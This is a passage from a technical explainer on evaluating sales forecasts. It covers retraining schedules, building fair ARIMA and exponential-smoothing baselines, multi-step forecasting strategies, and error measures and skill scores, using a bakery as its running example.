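where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the forecasts for date $t$ from one origin and from the next, and the sum runs over the $m$ dates that both origins cover (one fewer than the horizon). For the loaves, the change is 200 × 6 / 86, or 14 percent. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a misprint, because two identical forecasts would then mean dividing by zero.)

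The study used M5, VN1 and 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, which mixes finance, economics, industry and other fields. Retraining less often generally kept forecasts as stable or made them more stable, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the model. On M5, moving from weekly to monthly retraining cut the instability measure from 0.497 to 0.086 for a convolutional network and from 0.120 to 0.039 for CatBoost. For LightGBM it barely changed, from 0.054 to 0.053, so nearly all the movement in LightGBM's forecasts came from new sales data rather than new parameters. The perceptron's forecasts became slightly less stable. Weighing accuracy and stability together, Zanotti recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and up to every 8 weeks for weekly data.

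Each time a neural network is retrained, its forecasts also change because of the random seed. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) isolates this effect by training the same model on the same data with ten different seeds and measuring the spread of the forecasts.

The stability study also includes ARIMA and exponential smoothing, but its results for them are easy to misread because the ARIMA models apparently received no new data between fits, while the global models did. On the M4 series, ARIMA's point error rose from 1.62 with weekly refitting to 5.67 with no refitting, while linear regression's stayed at 1.58. Zanotti concludes that global models cope better with infrequent retraining. But ARIMA's forecast change fell to 0.000 when it was never refitted, which can't happen if a model takes in new observations. An ARIMA model with old parameters and fresh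 data would probably have lost much less accuracy.

### Keeping the model's form

*On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (Spiliotis and Petropoulos, 2024) studies exponential smoothing, a family of local models that forecast from a weighted average of past values, with less weight on older ones. To fit one, forecasters choose its form (for example, whether it has a trend or a seasonal pattern) and then estimate its parameters, such as how quickly the weights decline. Many do both every time they forecast.

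Spiliotis and Petropoulos compared update schedules on two large sets of monthly and daily series, ranging from re-selecting the model form and re-estimating all parameters at every review to never updating anything. Keeping the form and re-estimating only some of the parameters gave similar or better accuracy than a full update, with much less computation. They report similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods. For the shop, this would mean refitting the model regularly but rarely retuning its hyperparameters.

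### Beyond stable retail sales

Zanotti attributes the accuracy results to stable demand. Neither M5 nor VN1 has strong trends or lasting changes in sales patterns over the test year, and he warns that the findings may not hold where the process generating the data changes.

Zanotti's findings don't always hold elsewhere. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2026) tested three neural forecasters on eight datasets covering electricity, traffic, weather and exchange rates. Retraining on a fixed schedule cut TimesNet's squared error from 0.538 to 0.398 on 15-minute readings from an electricity transformer, and from 0.600 to 0.463 on road traffic. But a linear model forecasting electricity use gained only 0.3 percent, and a transformer model forecasting exchange rates got about 6 percent worse. Kwak and colleagues continued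 training on the latest 1,000 observations, whereas Zanotti refitted on the whole history. Continued training adapts a model faster, but it can also make the model fit a short, unusual stretch of data.

Pretrained forecasters avoid refitting because they take in recent data as inputs, but the analyst still has to choose how much history to supply. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) gave two such models the latest 12 weeks of data from German heating networks and found that longer histories did not help. The study leaves open whether these models can quickly distinguish relevant data from outdated data after a change.

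### Retraining when errors rise

The shop could retrain only when its forecasts get worse, rather than on a fixed schedule. The simplest rule is to retrain when the average error over the last few weeks passes a threshold. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of errors.

A rule that triggers retraining when forecast error passes a threshold reacts late if the horizon is long. For example, a shop can't fully score a 28-day forecast made on day 710 until day 738. By then it also knows 21 errors from the forecast made on day 717, 14 from day 724 and 7 from day 731. If the test includes a trigger, the trigger must run inside the walk-forward loop and use only the errors known by that point, and the analyst must set the threshold before the test.

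Kwak and colleagues' method, PILOT, tries to act earlier by predicting the rise in error. A small neural network takes in recent forecast errors and estimates how much higher the average error will be over the next 48 hours than over the last 48. The network trains on a stretch of past data that the forecaster did not train on. PILOT triggers retraining when the estimate is more than one standard deviation above its running average, and at most once every 100 hours.

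PILOT had the best average rank of seven policies for all three forecasters. Its advantage over a fixed schedule was statistically significant for two of them but not for TimesNet (p = 0.37), and the gains were usually small. With the linear model, PILOT also did better on seven of eight datasets than the same number of retrainings spread evenly over the test. That comparison is hard to interpret because, on one dataset, the evenly spread version had an error of 0.562 with about 17 retrainings, while the fixed schedule in the main experiment had an error of 0.451 with 16. Two evenly spaced schedules with nearly the same number of retrainings should not differ that much, so something besides timing probably affected the result.

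Simpler triggers have done worse. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations of classifiers on data streams with a limited number of retrainings. On artificial data with a sudden change, a fixed schedule was 8.6 percentage points more accurate after the change than an error threshold, and 9.0 points more accurate than ADWIN, a statistical detector for shifts in the average error. With a gradual change, the leads were 9.8 and 16.0 points. The threshold rule had typically used two-thirds or more of its retrainings on random noise before the change, and ADWIN often missed gradual changes. The triggers did slightly better only when the data alternated between two patterns, and that advantage was not significant. When the classifier adjusted its parameters after every observation, no retraining policy made a practical difference.

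Dasari's classifiers were linear and learned the right answer immediately, so the results may not carry over to 28-day sales forecasts. The bank study by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues is closer to the shop's problem. They forecast processor and memory use two weeks ahead for 16 series, with a separate LightGBM model for each. Their detector checks the data for changes in properties such as variance and does not use the forecast errors. Retraining when it detected a change was about as accurate as monthly retraining in most cases, but monthly retraining did better when the data changed quickly.

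A detector also needs tuning. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), which does not cover forecasting, one detector never fired, and two others fired so often that they used more energy than retraining on a schedule. A fixed schedule with extra retraining when errors jump might limit both problems. Dasari suggested this combination but did not test it.

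## Building a fair ARIMA baseline

The shop's test loop saves baseline forecasts alongside the learned model's at every origin. An average error of five loaves a day could be excellent for a product with erratic sales and poor for one that sells 40 loaves almost every day. Comparing that error with a simpler method's error on the same days shows which. ARIMA is the usual comparison for learned models, but it is easy to set up badly, and a bad ARIMA model makes any model compared with it look good.

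### Why an error needs a baseline

The naive forecast is optimal for a random walk:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. To see why, suppose a neural network adds an adjustment $\delta$ to the last value. Its expected squared error is

$$E\left[(\varepsilon_{t+1} - \delta)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \delta^2$$

so any adjustment makes the network worse than the naive forecast on average. It can still win a short test by luck. If the noise is normal and the network moves each forecast up or down by a tenth of $\sigma$, it will beat the naive forecast in about 36 percent of tests with 50 forecasts, and in almost none with 5,000.

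Plotting forecasts and actual values over time can make a model with no skill look accurate. Over 500 steps of a random walk, one-step naive forecasts typically account for about 98 percent of the variance of the series, because the series wanders much further in 500 steps than it moves in one. A network that has roughly learned to repeat the last value will look just as good. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot of forecasts against actual values, which removes the time axis, but on a random walk those points also lie close to the diagonal. Plotting the forecast change against the actual change is better, because it gives a shapeless cloud if the model has no skill.

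On real series that are close to random walks, improvements over the naive forecast are often only a few percent. If a one-step stock price forecast has half the error of the naive forecast, the cause is more likely to be a mistake in the test than a good model.

### How ARIMA works

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model has $p$ autoregressive terms, $d$ rounds of differencing and $q$ moving-average terms.

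*Differencing* replaces a series with its changes, so the values 100 and 104 become a change of 4. A growing series has no fixed average level, but its changes may have one, which makes them easier to model. If the changes also drift, the analyst can difference again. To forecast the series itself, the model adds the forecast changes back up, which is the "integrated" part of the name.

*Autoregressive* terms predict the next value from previous values. Take an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant. It expects each change to be half the previous one. If the last two values are 100 and 104, the last change was 4, and the forecasts are:

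| Step | Forecast change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 104 + 2 = 106 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 106 + 1 = 107 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 107 + 0.5 = 107.5 |

Later forecasts approach 108 and level off.

*Moving-average* terms use past forecast errors. If the model forecast 100 and the actual value was 104, the error was 4, and the moving-average coefficient determines how much of that error goes into the next forecast. With $w_t$ for the differenced series, the whole model is

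$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

where $c$ is a constant, the $\phi$s are the autoregressive coefficients, the $\theta$s are the moving-average coefficients, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the one-step error at time $t$. Some sources, including a table in Nixtla's documentation, put minus signs in front of the moving-average terms, so the same model can have coefficients of opposite sign in two places.

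Several simpler methods are special cases. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant forecasts no change, so it is the naive forecast. With a constant, it becomes the drift forecast. ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant corresponds to *simple exponential smoothing*, which forecasts a weighted average of the last value and the last forecast. Its next forecast is $y_t + \theta(y_t - \hat{y}_t)$, and setting $\theta = \alpha - 1$ gives

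$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t + (\alpha - 1)(y_t - \hat{y}_t) = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat{y}_t$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the last forecast was 100 and the actual value was 104, then the next forecast is 101.2. The forecast is the same for every later step, as the university course text *ARIMA Models* points out. If $\alpha$ is 1, the method is again the naive forecast.

The seasonal version adds a second set of terms that look back whole seasons. The notation is ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$, where $m$ is the length of the season, such as 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern. In full,

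$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\, y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $B$ means "one step earlier", so $B y_t = y_{t-1}$ and $B^7 y_t = y_{t-7}$, and the Greek letters are polynomials that hold the coefficients. For an ARIMA$(1,0,0)(0,1,0)_7$ model with a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant, multiplying out gives

$$y_t = y_{t-7} + 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-8}) + \varepsilon_t$$

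The forecast for Monday is last Monday's sales plus half of the increase in sales between the last two Sundays. If the shop sold 30 loaves last Monday, 44 on the earlier Sunday and 50 on the later one, the forecast is 33. Without the autoregressive term, the model is the seasonal naive forecast.

### Choosing the orders automatically

*Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) describes the search that researchers usually mean by "auto-ARIMA". The `auto.arima` function in R's forecast package implements it, and Nixtla's StatsForecast library has a Python version.

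The search first chooses how many times to difference the series. It uses the KPSS test, which assumes that no differencing is needed unless the data give strong evidence otherwise. If the test rejects that assumption, the search differences the series and tests again, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Hyndman and Khandakar prefer this test because many alternatives assume the opposite, which leads to too much differencing and worse forecasts. For seasonal data, a separate test decides whether to take a seasonal difference before the search applies the KPSS test.

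The search then chooses the other orders with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2(p+q+P+Q+k)$$

$L$ is the likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted model explains the data, and $k$ is 1 if the model has a constant and 0 otherwise. A lower AIC is better, so an extra term has to raise $\log L$ by more than 1 to be worth including. The AIC can't be used to choose the amount of differencing, because models with different differencing are fitted to different data, so their likelihoods are not comparable.

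With default limits of 5 for $p$ and $q$ and 2 for $P$ and $Q$, there are 648 possible models even after the differencing is fixed. Fitting them all would be slow, so the search moves through them in steps:

1. Fit four starting models. For seasonal data these are $(2,d,2)(1,D,1)$, $(0,d,0)(0,D,0)$, $(1,d,0)(1,D,0)$ and $(0,d,1)(0,D,1)$. Keep the one with the lowest AIC.
2. Try up to 17 variations on it. Eight change one order by one, eight change $p$ and $q$ together or $P$ and $Q$ together, and one adds or removes the constant.
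3. When a variation has a lower AIC, make it the current model and repeat step 2. Stop when no variation is better.

The search also rejects models that are numerically unstable or cause errors during fitting. It uses only training data, so the analyst can run it inside the walk-forward loop without an inner set of test periods.

According to its manual page, R Documentation's *auto.arima*, the function has changed slightly since the 2008 version. It now uses AICc, a version of the AIC with a heavier penalty on short series, and decides on seasonal differencing from a measure of how strong the seasonal pattern is. It considers at most 94 models. For series with more than 150 observations or a season longer than 12 steps, it compares models using approximate fits, as it would for the shop's daily sales. The manual recommends turning off both the stepwise search and the approximation if the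 analyst has only one series and some time to spare. If a neural network gets 50 rounds of tuning on that series, ARIMA should get at least this fuller search.

The analyst has to supply the season length. R treats a plain list of numbers as having no season, so the search never tries a seasonal term. ARIMA handles only one season length, so if the shop sets $m$ to 7, the yearly pattern has to come from outside variables such as holidays.

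Automatic selection is weakest on short series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared it on simulated data with an ARIMA model that used the true orders and estimated only the coefficients. On three of the simulated processes, with 24 observations, automatic selection had an error 9.9 to 13.9 percent higher than that model. With only two full seasons of data, both the R and Python versions almost never chose a seasonal model. The seasonal naive forecast is therefore an essential second baseline on short seasonal series.

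### Exponential smoothing and Theta

Exponential smoothing, or ETS (error, trend, seasonality), extends the weighted average above. A model keeps a running estimate of the level and, if needed, of the trend and the seasonal pattern, and adjusts each estimate after every observation. The trend and the seasonal pattern can each be absent, additive or multiplicative, and either kind of trend can be damped so that it fades out. With two kinds of error, that gives 30 models, and the software usually picks one by information criterion.

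The usual form of Theta removes any seasonal pattern, forecasts what remains, and puts the pattern back. According to the forecast package's guide on R-universe, the core of the method is equivalent to a special case of simple exponential smoothing with drift, so its forecast is a flat line plus a linear trend.

Every linear ETS model is a special case of ARIMA, but the multiplicative ETS models have no ARIMA equivalent. In the M3 competition, which covered 3,003 series, ARIMA did better than exponential smoothing on the annual series but worse on the seasonal ones. Hyndman has speculated that having more ARIMA models to choose from adds uncertainty and so harms the forecasts.

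Information criteria aren't comparable between ARIMA and ETS, because the two families compute the likelihood differently. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, a chapter of an online textbook that Hyndman co-wrote, uses a walk-forward test instead. On Australian air passenger numbers, the one-step-ahead mean squared error was 7.9 for ETS and 9.6 for ARIMA. On quarterly cement production, ARIMA fitted the training data slightly better but had a larger error on the test data, 0.200 compared with 0.184 for ETS.

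An analyst who runs only auto-ARIMA may be comparing the learned model with one of the weaker standard methods. *MetaARIMA* (2026) found that auto-ARIMA did not beat automatic ETS and Theta on average rank over nine datasets. Its own method, which learns from other series which ARIMA configurations to use, beat auto-ARIMA on seven of the nine, so some of the weakness comes from the automatic search rather than ARIMA itself. ETS and Theta take little time to fit, so the analyst can run both.

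The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of method. On one simulated seasonal process with 96 observations, *Foundation or Formula?* measured a scaled error of 1.04 for R's automatic ETS and 2.41 for the version in StatsForecast. The errors are divided by the seasonal naive method's average error on the training data. The Python optimiser produced a seasonal pattern that hardly changed over time, while R's produced one that adapted quickly.

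### How baselines end up too weak

Leaving out seasonal terms is a common way to weaken ARIMA, and Hewamalage and colleagues give it as an example of the bad benchmarks they regularly see. Suppose the shop sells 30 loaves every weekday and 60 on each day of the weekend. An ARIMA(1,0,1) model's forecasts for several weeks ahead settle near the average of 39 loaves, with an average error of 12 loaves a day, while the seasonal naive forecast has no error. A neural network that learned only the day-of-week pattern would appear to beat ARIMA by a wide margin.

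*Quantum machine learning geospatial time-series by seasonal encoding* (2026) proposes a method built around the season for forecasting monthly rainfall, but its ARIMA baseline has no seasonal terms. The baseline is otherwise careful. The researchers chose the orders from a grid of 182 combinations, refitted the model on all 434 months before the test, and fed it each new month's rainfall. The chosen model, ARIMA(7,0,6), can produce cycles of its own, so the missing terms may have hurt accuracy less than they would have in a small model. Still, a seasonal ARIMA would have been easy to include.

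The comparison is also unfair if ARIMA forecasts the whole test period once while the rival model receives new data. Take a random walk whose daily changes have standard deviation $\sigma$, and a test period of 100 days. An ARIMA(0,1,0) model that forecasts all 100 days from a single origin has a typical error of $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ on day $k$, and its root mean squared error over the period is about $7.1\sigma$. A network that receives each day's value before forecasting the next can repeat that value and have a typical error of $\sigma$. The network would look about seven times as accurate, although both models use the naive forecast.

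A milder version is to refit ARIMA less often than the learned model, or to give it no new observations between fits, as apparently happened in Zanotti's study of forecast stability.

People often cut corners to save computing time. With 1,000 products and 52 origins, the shop would need 52,000 automatic searches, which would take three days on one processor core at five seconds each. Using only the last few months of history is faster, but it can remove the yearly pattern and leaves less data for estimating the coefficients. Some comparisons fit ARIMA only to the neural network's input window, which for the shop would be 56 days, while the network is trained on at least 710. It is better to search for the orders once every 13 weeks and re-estimate only the coefficients in between, which needs 4,000 searches. Shortening the data only for order selection, as R's `truncate` option does, is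 less harmful because the final fit still uses the whole series.

Outside variables can also make the comparison unfair. If the network uses prices and promotions while ARIMA uses only past sales, the difference in error reflects the extra data as well as the model. ARIMA can use outside variables too, as extra terms in a regression. If the shop currently uses a plain ARIMA model, the analyst can include it as a baseline, but should add a version with the extra variables.

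The training objective also affects whether the comparison is fair. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every model by absolute error but train only their own model to minimise it, while the rivals minimise squared error. Fitting ARIMA normally comes close to minimising squared error. For sales with occasional large spikes, the two objectives lead to different forecasts, because minimising absolute error targets the median and minimising squared error targets the mean.

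A comparison can also be unfair to the learned model. ARIMA handles changing levels only by differencing, which is just as easy to do before training a neural network, yet some papers state that machine-learning models can't handle them. Without differencing or a similar step, a model trained on sales between 20 and 50 loaves may be unable to forecast 70.

### A case with 45 stores

*Leveraging Spatial-Temporal Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Store Sales Forecasting* (Manish and Dayama, 2025) compares a graph neural network, which learns links between stores, with ARIMA, XGBoost and an LSTM. The data cover about 140 weeks of sales, from February 2010 to October 2012, for each of 45 Walmart stores. The paper reports that the graph network's error on Store 37 was 2.08 percent, nearly half that of ARIMA. It also states that the baselines were strong and used identical features and data splits,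 but its own description contradicts this.

| Model | What it predicts | Test data | Total error as a share of sales | Closer than the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Weekly change in log sales | Last 20% of 12-week windows | 4.93% | 49.0% of cases |
| XGBoost | Sales | Last 20% of weeks | 4.99% | 48.2% |
| LSTM | Log sales | Last 15% of 10-week sequences | 12.95% | 18.1% |
| ARIMA | Sales | Last 20% of weeks | 13.36% | 22.1% |

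ARIMA's test period covers about 28 weeks, starting in April 2012, while the LSTM's covers about 20 weeks, starting in June. Neither includes Thanksgiving or Christmas, when retail sales are hardest to forecast.

ARIMA also had a worse set-up than the graph network. Every store got an ARIMA(1,0,1) model with no differencing, seasonal terms or log transform. Manish and Dayama say they fixed the order because preliminary checks showed no consistent advantage from choosing it store by store. But the graph network predicts the change since last week and adds it to last week's actual sales, so it starts from the naive forecast. An ARIMA model with $d = 1$ would have had the same starting point.

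Manish and Dayama blame ARIMA's poor results largely on its inability to use outside variables or information from other stores. Yet according to their methods section, ARIMA received all the numeric features, of which there were more than 30. One was sales 52 weeks earlier, which don't exist for the first year of data. They filled such gaps with nearby values, so only about 60 of the 112 or so training weeks for each store had a real figure for that feature. Fitting 30 coefficients to so little data, with no penalty on large ones, is likely to produce poor forecasts, and may well have hurt ARIMA more than a lack of variables did.

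The last column of the table shows that ARIMA was closer to the actual sales than the last observed value in only 22 percent of cases. Repeating the last value is itself an ARIMA(0,1,0) forecast, so a simpler model from the same family did at least as well in the other 78 percent. Even the graph network beat the last value slightly less than half the time. It could still have a lower average error if its wins were by larger margins than its losses, but the paper does not report the total error of the last-value forecast, so its evidence that the graph network is better than a simple method is weak. The network's lead over XGBoost is also only 0.06 percentage points.

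### Checklist for equal treatment

- **Dates:** Score every model on the same origins, steps and dates. If one model has no forecast for a date, drop that date for all of them.
- **New data:** Give every model all the observations up to each origin, including those inside the gap.
- **Season:** Set the season length, then check how many of the chosen ARIMA models have seasonal terms. If the data are clearly seasonal and few do, fix that first.
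- **Orders:** Choose them separately for each series, using only data from before the origin.
- **Refitting:** Refit each model as often as it will be refitted in use, and report the schedule.
- **History:** Fit ARIMA on the full training window, or test whether a shorter one loses accuracy.
- **Outside variables:** Make the same variables available to every model, and let ARIMA leave out those that don't help.
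- **Transformations:** If one model gets logarithms or differencing, try them on the others.
- **Objective:** Train each model for the error measure that will score it, as far as the software allows.
- **Other baselines:** Run ETS, Theta, and the naive and seasonal naive forecasts alongside ARIMA.
- **Sanity check:** If ARIMA does much worse than the naive forecast, look for a mistake in the set-up before reporting the comparison.
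- **Software:** Name the package, version and settings for the baselines as well as for the learned model.

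## Scoring forecasts several steps ahead

The learned model and the baselines forecast the same days, 28 steps from each of 52 origins, which gives 1,456 errors per model for each product. How the analyst combines those errors into a score can change which model ranks first. The method a model uses to forecast through day 28 also affects how its errors grow over that period.

### Three ways to forecast many steps

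As a reminder, a *recursive* model feeds its own one-day forecasts back in as inputs. With $f$ for the fitted model and $d$ past values as inputs, the first two steps are

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = f(y_t, \dots, y_{t-d+1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+2} = f(\hat{y}_{t+1}, y_t, \dots, y_{t-d+2})$$

The *direct* strategy trains a separate model $f_h$ for each step, and every one of them uses only real observations as inputs:

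$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = f_h(y_t, \dots, y_{t-d+1}), \qquad h = 1, \dots, H$$

A *multi-output* model $F$ produces the whole horizon at once:

$$(\hat{y}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{y}_{t+H}) = F(y_t, \dots, y_{t-d+1})$$

ARIMA is recursive, and the shop's learned model is multi-output. Many machine-learning papers also call multi-output models "direct", so readers have to check which kind a paper means. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) surveys about 35 small neural forecasters, almost all of which are multi-output.

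Errors in recursive forecasts can compound. If a model's one-day forecast is always 2 percent too high and true sales stay level, the forecast for day 28 is $1.02^{28}$ times the true value, or 74 percent too high. But errors don't always keep growing. Suppose sales are 10 loaves above average and the excess shrinks by 10 percent a day, while the model predicts 20 percent. The error is 1 loaf on day 1, peaks at 2.7 on day 6, and falls to 0.5 by day 28, because both paths return to the average. A model that takes the last seven days' sales as inputs has only its own forecasts as inputs from day 8 on.

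Direct models avoid compounding because no forecast becomes an input, but the shop would need 28 of them, each with its own estimation errors. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) point out in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* that separately fitted models can produce a broken curve even when the best forecast is a straight line. A multi-output model avoids both problems, but it has to use the same structure for tomorrow and for four weeks ahead. If it trains on average squared error, the late steps can also dominate training because their errors are largest.

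Experiments have not settled which strategy is best. Ben Taieb and colleagues list earlier studies that contradict one another. In their own test on 111 series from the NN5 forecasting competition, multi-output strategies did best, but they used only one learning algorithm, which forecasts from similar stretches of the past. *Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test on 18 datasets, with five kinds of model and horizons of 10 to 80 steps, in which no strategy was consistently ahead. It also tests hybrids, in which one strategy makes a first forecast and another forecasts its errors. The best new hybrid beat the best existing strategy in over 84 percent of 1,080 experiments. That figure probably overstates the hybrids' advantage, because the best hybrid was picked from far more candidates than the best existing strategy.

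The textbook view is that recursive forecasts are biased (wrong in the same way however much data the model has) and direct forecasts are variable (sensitive to the particular training sample). Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that this is too simple. Take a linear model with two past values, $\hat{y}_{t+1} = b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1}$. Applying it twice gives

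$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = (b_1^2 + b_2)\,y_t + b_1 b_2\,y_{t-1}$$

The recursive model can reproduce any two coefficients of a direct two-step model with some choice of $b_1$ and $b_2$, because finding $b_1$ means solving a cubic equation, which always has a real solution. So the recursive model has no extra bias here. This result depends on the number of inputs. With only one past value, the recursive model's two-step coefficient is $b_1^2$, so it can't match a direct model whose coefficient is negative.

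Applying a nonlinear model repeatedly can produce more complicated functions than a direct model of the same size, so recursion may even have less bias. In an experiment on electricity-transformer data, a very small recursive network had a lower average error than a direct one over 50 seeds, but its error varied more from seed to seed. The forecasts went only two steps ahead, so the result is weak evidence about step 28. In simulations, recursion tended to do better when most of the randomness was in the process itself, and direct forecasting when most of it was measurement error, such as miscounted stock.

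*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, recommends choosing the strategy as part of model selection. In the shop's test, that means trying the candidate strategies in the inner loop, as with tree depth. The review also describes a compromise that keeps the recursive form but fits the model to minimise its errors over the whole horizon instead of one step ahead.

### Scoring a recursive model with true values

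Recursive neural networks often train by *teacher forcing*, in which the network receives the true previous value at each step instead of its own forecast. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) explains that this speeds up training but often makes the network perform worse in use, because it never learns to handle errors in its own forecasts.

Teacher forcing is legitimate in training, because all the values come from before the origin, but it is a serious mistake in a test. At step 15, the network would receive actual sales for day 14, which the shop doesn't have when it makes the forecast, so every 28-day forecast would be a series of one-day forecasts. On a random walk, this would make the naive forecast look 3.8 times as accurate over 28 steps as it is. The same distortion occurs when ARIMA forecasts from a single origin while the other model receives new data.

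A model can easily end up using future data when the test code reuses the training function. To check for this, the analyst can replace all sales after the origin with random numbers and run the forecast again. If any forecast changes, the model is using future data.

Some papers score forecasts both recursively and with true past values fed in. Mohanty (2026), in *StockBot 2.0*, does this for seven neural networks on Apple and Microsoft share prices and describes the scores with true prices as an upper bound on accuracy. Yet for the models trained to forecast one day ahead, the recursive forecasts had the lower error in 10 of 14 cases. Knowing yesterday's true price should help a lot in forecasting today's, so the result suggests a problem in the models or the test. Only the recursive scores could apply to real multi-day forecasts, and even those are doubtful here.

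### Error measures

The two basic measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error. Over $n$ forecasts,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |y - \hat{y}|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}$$

The *quantile loss* scores a forecast of a particular quantile, such as the level that sales should stay below on 90 percent of days. For quantile level $q$, the loss on one forecast is

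$$L_q = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y - \hat{y}| & \text{if sales are above the forecast} \\ 2(1-q)\,|y - \hat{y}| & \text{if sales are below it} \end{cases}$$

At $q = 0.9$, each loaf the forecast is short by adds 1.8 to the loss, and each loaf it is over by adds 0.2. At $q = 0.5$, the loss equals the absolute error. Some papers leave out the factor of 2, which halves every score.

Each measure has a different best forecast. Raising a forecast by one loaf reduces the absolute error by one on days when sales are higher than the forecast, and increases it by one on days when they are lower. These effects balance when half the days fall on each side, so the best forecast for MAE is the median. For squared error, it is the mean. For the quantile loss at 0.9, a forecast that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is the level that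 sales exceed on one day in ten.

Take a cake that sells nothing on 60 percent of days and 10 on the other 40 percent. These are the average scores for three constant forecasts:

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Quantile loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | **4.0** | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 (mean) | 4.8 | **4.9** | 4.8 |
| 10 (90 percent quantile) | 6.0 | 7.7 | **1.2** |

The median minimizes MAE, and for a cake that sells on fewer than half of days, the median is zero. A shop that picked its model by MAE and baked to the forecast would therefore never bake that cake. The shop needs the mean to estimate the total flour for a month, and a high quantile to avoid running out.

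The mismatch also affects comparisons between models. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark of forecasts for European power markets, includes several models trained on squared error, which therefore forecast the mean. This puts them at a disadvantage on MAE for skewed quantities such as solar power, so the benchmark also reports RMSE. In practice the difference may be small. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study in which most measures agreed on the best methods when the sample was large, and training on one measure and scoring on another hardly affected accuracy. The risk is greatest for products like the cake, whose mean and median are far apart.

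The analyst should also report the average signed error, or *bias*. A forecast that is always three loaves too high has the same MAE as one that is three too high or three too low at random, but the first leaves the shop with 84 unsold loaves after 28 days.

MAE and RMSE are in loaves, so products with large sales dominate an average over products. Two common measures remove the scale by dividing by the seasonal naive method's error on the training data:

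$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}}, \qquad \text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}}$$

To get the denominators, the analyst forecasts each day in the training data, from day $m+1$ on, with the value from $m$ days earlier, then takes the MAE and RMSE of those forecasts. Here $m$ is the season length, which is 7 for the shop. With $m = 1$, the denominators use the plain naive forecast. The ideal forecast is the median for MASE, as for MAE, and the mean for RMSSE, as for RMSE. Dividing the quantile loss by the MASE denominator gives a scaled quantile loss.

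A forecast with a MASE above 1 can still beat the naive forecast at long horizons, though people often read it as worse. With $m = 1$, the denominator measures the naive forecast's errors one day ahead, and forecasting 28 days ahead is much harder. On a random walk, the naive forecast itself has a MASE of about 3.6 over 28 steps, and no other forecast can do better on average. Hewamalage and colleagues add that MASE values from datasets with different horizons aren't comparable for the same reason. The denominator can also be close to zero if a product hardly sold during the training period, and then that product can dominate the average.

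Percentage errors are easier to explain to managers but have worse problems. They are undefined on any day the shop sells nothing. Forecasting 150 loaves when sales are 100 is a 50 percent error, but forecasting 100 when sales are 150 is only a 33 percent error, so choosing models by percentage error favours low forecasts.

### Skill scores

A *skill score* compares a model's error with a baseline's on the same test days. If the seasonal naive forecast has an MAE of 10 loaves and the model has 8, the skill score is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. Unlike MASE, it uses the baseline's error on the test days, so an unusually difficult month affects both the model and the baseline. EnergyBench scales its errors this way.

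To combine many products or datasets, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, take the geometric mean of the error ratios:

$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

Here $E_r$ is the model's error on task $r$, $B_r$ is the baseline's, and $R$ is the number of tasks.

The ordinary average of error ratios can favor either forecaster, depending on which one's error is the denominator. Suppose the model has half the baseline's error on bread and twice its error on cakes. The ratios of model error to baseline error are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so the model looks 25 percent worse than the baseline. Dividing the baseline's error by the model's gives 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so the baseline looks 25 percent worse than the model. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

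The geometric mean also keeps the ranking of two models the same whatever the baseline. Dividing model 1's score by model 2's gives

$$\frac{\left(\prod E_r^{(1)}/B_r\right)^{1/R}}{\left(\prod E_r^{(2)}/B_r\right)^{1/R}} = \left(\prod \frac{E_r^{(1)}}{E_r^{(2)}}\right)^{1/R}$$

and the baseline cancels out. With ordinary averages, changing the baseline can change the winner.

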